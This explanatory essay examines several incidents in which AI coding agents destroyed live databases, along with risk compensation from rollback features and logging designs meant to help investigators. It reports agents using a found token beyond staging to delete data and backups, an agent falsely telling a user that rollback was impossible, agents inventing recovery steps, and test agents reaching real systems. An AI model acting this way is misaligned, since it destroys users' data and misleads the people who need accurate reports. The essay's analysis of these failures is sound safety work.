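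The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin reported in a 19 July post, quoted by the AI Incident Database, that the rollback had in fact worked. Replit's spokesperson confirmed in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that checkpoints had reversed the damage. He said the agent had made up its claim, and that Replit now has it search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

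The freeze therefore protected Lemkin less than he expected. The rollback was more useful than the agent had told him, and if he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand instead of restoring it.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that he gave the agent more freedom because he could roll back. He kept using Replit after the recovery, but with less enthusiasm, and complained that it didn't properly separate preview, staging and live systems.

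### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, describes losing the company's live database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane writes that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment on 24 April when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a token (a digital key) it had found in an unrelated file. That volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, so a user who relied on interrupting the agent would have had almost no chance to stop it.

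PocketOS had backups, a staging environment and written safety rules for the agent. Despite the rules, the agent used the token to reach beyond staging. Railway kept the ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, so they seemed to have been lost with it. Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

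Accounts of the data loss differ. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports an estimated three months of lost data, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor dated 27 April 2026, records the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss".

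But Crane posted that same day that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his post and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says the data was recovered, and adds that the backups had only looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane had been publicly attacking Railway and had contacted lawyers, so his agreement with the company is better evidence than the earlier reports. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with any bookings made on the old copy over the weekend.

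Customers could not count on Railway to repeat its rescue of PocketOS. In *Database Recovery*, its support bot told another user, persone950, that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad cited Railway's post about PocketOS and asked for the same help. Railway says in that post that it keeps disaster backups for every customer, but it doesn't promise to use them after a mistaken deletion.

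Crane doesn't say that protection led PocketOS to allow more. His team had created the token to manage web domains, and he writes that they would never have stored it had they known it could delete live data. They may have watched the agent less closely because it was working in staging, as many developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues might have done, but he doesn't mention this. The Daily WTF offers a different explanation, that people like the PocketOS team turn off approval steps and get away with it until something goes wrong, which would mean their confidence came from a run of luck.

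### A live database in place of a test one, July 2026

A developer building a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database and let it read his code, run commands and fix database problems on its own. Within ten minutes, the agent had emptied the database. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

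The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing database layouts. Before changing a layout, older versions of Prisma replay all past changes in a "shadow database", a disposable copy that shows what the real one should look like. Prisma wipes this copy at the start of each run without asking. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so someone has to supply an address. The agent supplied the address of the live database, which Prisma's documentation warned against.

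A shadow database works much like a small staging environment, but in this case the test procedure itself destroyed the data because it ran in the wrong place. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version without shadow databases, but he is also admitting a flaw in his company's product.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the command dropped all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Antipov reports that the agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was to blame. He recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site. The database dates the event to 28 July, though one article it lists says early August, which can't be right because Antipov published on 30 July.

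The developer wrote on Reddit that he had built the project with weaker models and "they never wiped my database". He seems to have trusted the new agent because of that experience and because he had heard a lot about Claude Code. He doesn't mention his backups as a reason. Madden suggests that many people give agents live passwords simply because it's convenient, especially on small projects.

### A television season, October 2026

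The most recent case may not have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

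TV4's news department at first repeated the claim about AI. *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (Observator News, 2026) reports that programme director Mia Lindqvist denied it in a later update. *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* (Utley, 2026) quotes her as blaming a "human factor" and saying it was "not AI". A person giving an agent too much access would also be a human factor, but she went further by denying that it was AI.

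Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that a backup system existed but failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November to 2027. The incident is good evidence that people should test their backups, but it would be a mistake to count it as damage by an AI agent unless somebody confirms that an agent was involved. None of these reports quotes anybody who relaxed their controls because of the backups.

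### How damage escapes

An agent with a powerful credential can do harm at a network address that its sandbox allows. If PocketOS had sandboxed its agent but allowed Railway's address for normal work, the deletion would still have gone through. Crane complained that every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that its interface did not make the choice obvious.

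Railway let users undo a deletion made on its website for 48 hours, but the same deletion made through its API took effect immediately. A user who had seen the undo button on the website could easily have expected to be able to undo API deletions too. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

An agent that deletes data can also delete backups stored with it. Besides the PocketOS case, Madden mentions an agent that deleted a hosted database together with its snapshots. Git can fail in the same way. It keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder. A backup gives much better protection if it is stored elsewhere and the agent has no credential that can delete it.

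Checkpoints and sandboxes do not cover messages and payments that an agent has already sent. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent made-up information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during test tasks, according to Observator News. Anthropic could send a correction, but it couldn't restore any time the police had spent on the false lead. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems.

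Restoring a database can also leave it inconsistent with payment records. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its newest customers no longer had accounts, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that he expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

**Disclosed secrets.** In the survey, agents leaked passwords, keys to online services and credentials developers use to log in to other computers. Someone who discovers a leak can replace the key to prevent further use of the old one, but that doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it. Rewinding the agent's work may make matters worse if it leads the user to think the problem is over.

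**Errors found late.** Zhong and colleagues note that users may not notice deleted code, especially when the deletion makes error messages disappear. The checkpoint may be gone by the time they find out. Kiro's checkpoints, for example, last only until the session ends. A consultant who spoke to IT Brew worked on an agent for a cleaning firm. The agent could overwrite a correct record of completed work and so affect people's pay. He added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary holding area. If it catches duplicates or other signs of overwriting, an employee may be able to undo the mistake.

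A rollback can erase good work along with the damage. A notice about Replit's rollback, quoted by The Stack (2025), warned that it would also remove the user's own later edits, any database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI. Losing the conversation can also destroy evidence of how the accident happened.

### What the cases show about cause

The first three cases show people misjudging what was protecting them, or how far an agent could reach. Lemkin overestimated the protection a freeze gave him, while Crane didn't realize how much access a token allowed. In the July case, the agent misidentified the database it was using. Not all of the mistakes are in the direction that risk compensation requires, since the rollback on Replit worked better than its user had reason to expect.

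Nobody in the four cases says they gave an agent more autonomy because of a protective feature, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did. An angry customer has good reason to describe the vendor's failures and little reason to mention that having backups made him less careful. He may not even know that it did, if people compensate without noticing, as Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment suggested.

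There is also a statistical reason not to expect much from single cases. In the earlier model, a user with *e* = 0.5 went from 100 tasks to 158 after getting a checkpoint. If every task carries the same small risk outside the protected scope, then

58 / 158 ≈ 37%

of such accidents come from tasks that she would not have run without the checkpoint. An investigator looking at 100 of them would have no way to pick out those 37, because each would look like an ordinary task that went wrong. Risk compensation could therefore be causing more than a third of these losses without any report mentioning it. It could just as well be causing none.

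The agent's own explanation doesn't help much either, because it can be wrong and the agent can't know why its user trusted it. Crane published what he called a confession, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. But an agent writes such an account afterwards, when asked, and Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. In 11% of the survey's reports with a known reaction, the agent gave a false account, in one case by inventing recovery steps.

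### Records that would help an investigator

Suppose the developer with the mail-order site gave her agent the live database password in May, and the agent deleted the customer table in June. To find out whether her checkpoints had encouraged her to share the password, an investigator would need to know what she had allowed the agent to do before then and what had changed just before she shared it.

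| Possible reason for the wider access | What the records might show |
| :-- | :-- |
| She felt protected | She added the password soon after a successful rewind, with no change of model or deadline |
| Approval fatigue | Her answers to permission prompts had been getting quicker for weeks |
| A better model | She widened access just after switching models |
| Convenience | A task failed for lack of the password, and she added it a few minutes later |
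| Protection got in the way | The sandbox blocked several commands just before she turned it off |
| She misunderstood the rollback | After the accident, she tried to rewind a change that it couldn't restore |

None of these patterns would be proof, and several could appear together, but they would narrow the possibilities much more than an angry post written the next day.

Most ordinary logs record only part of this. A security specialist interviewed by IT Brew recommends recording who or what ran each operation, on which object, when, and what changed. That would help repair the customer table but wouldn't explain the password. YoloFS records more of it, because it also logs each access request that it blocks or refers to the user, and each change to the access rules. An investigator could see in that log when the user loosened a rule and what the agent was trying to do at the time.

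The log should record which protective features were on, what the product had told the user about their limits, and which rollbacks succeeded. Without the successful rollbacks, investigators will see only the cases where recovery failed. When a user gives an agent a powerful credential, the product could also ask for a one-line reason. The answer might be incomplete, but the user would give it before knowing about the accident. Asking only when the credential gives access to live databases, payments or similar systems would avoid adding to approval fatigue.

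The log needs to be stored where neither the agent nor a rollback can change it. If Replit's rollback removes the conversation, the company should keep a separate copy. The log should also leave out the passwords themselves, or an agent could leak them from there too.

With records like these, a company could study rare losses without an enormous trial. Suppose it finds 200 users who suffered a serious loss that no rollback could have prevented, and picks 800 similar users who didn't. If 120 of the first group had rollback, and 400 of the second, the odds of such a loss for users with rollback would be

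(120 / 80) / (400 / 400) = 1.5

times the odds for users without it. Since the rollback couldn't have prevented these losses, the gap would probably come from how people used their agents or from what kind of people had chosen rollback.

To separate the two, the company should compare users who gave their agents similar autonomy before rollback was available. If rollback leads people to hand over more work, matching users on current autonomy instead would remove the effect the company is trying to measure.
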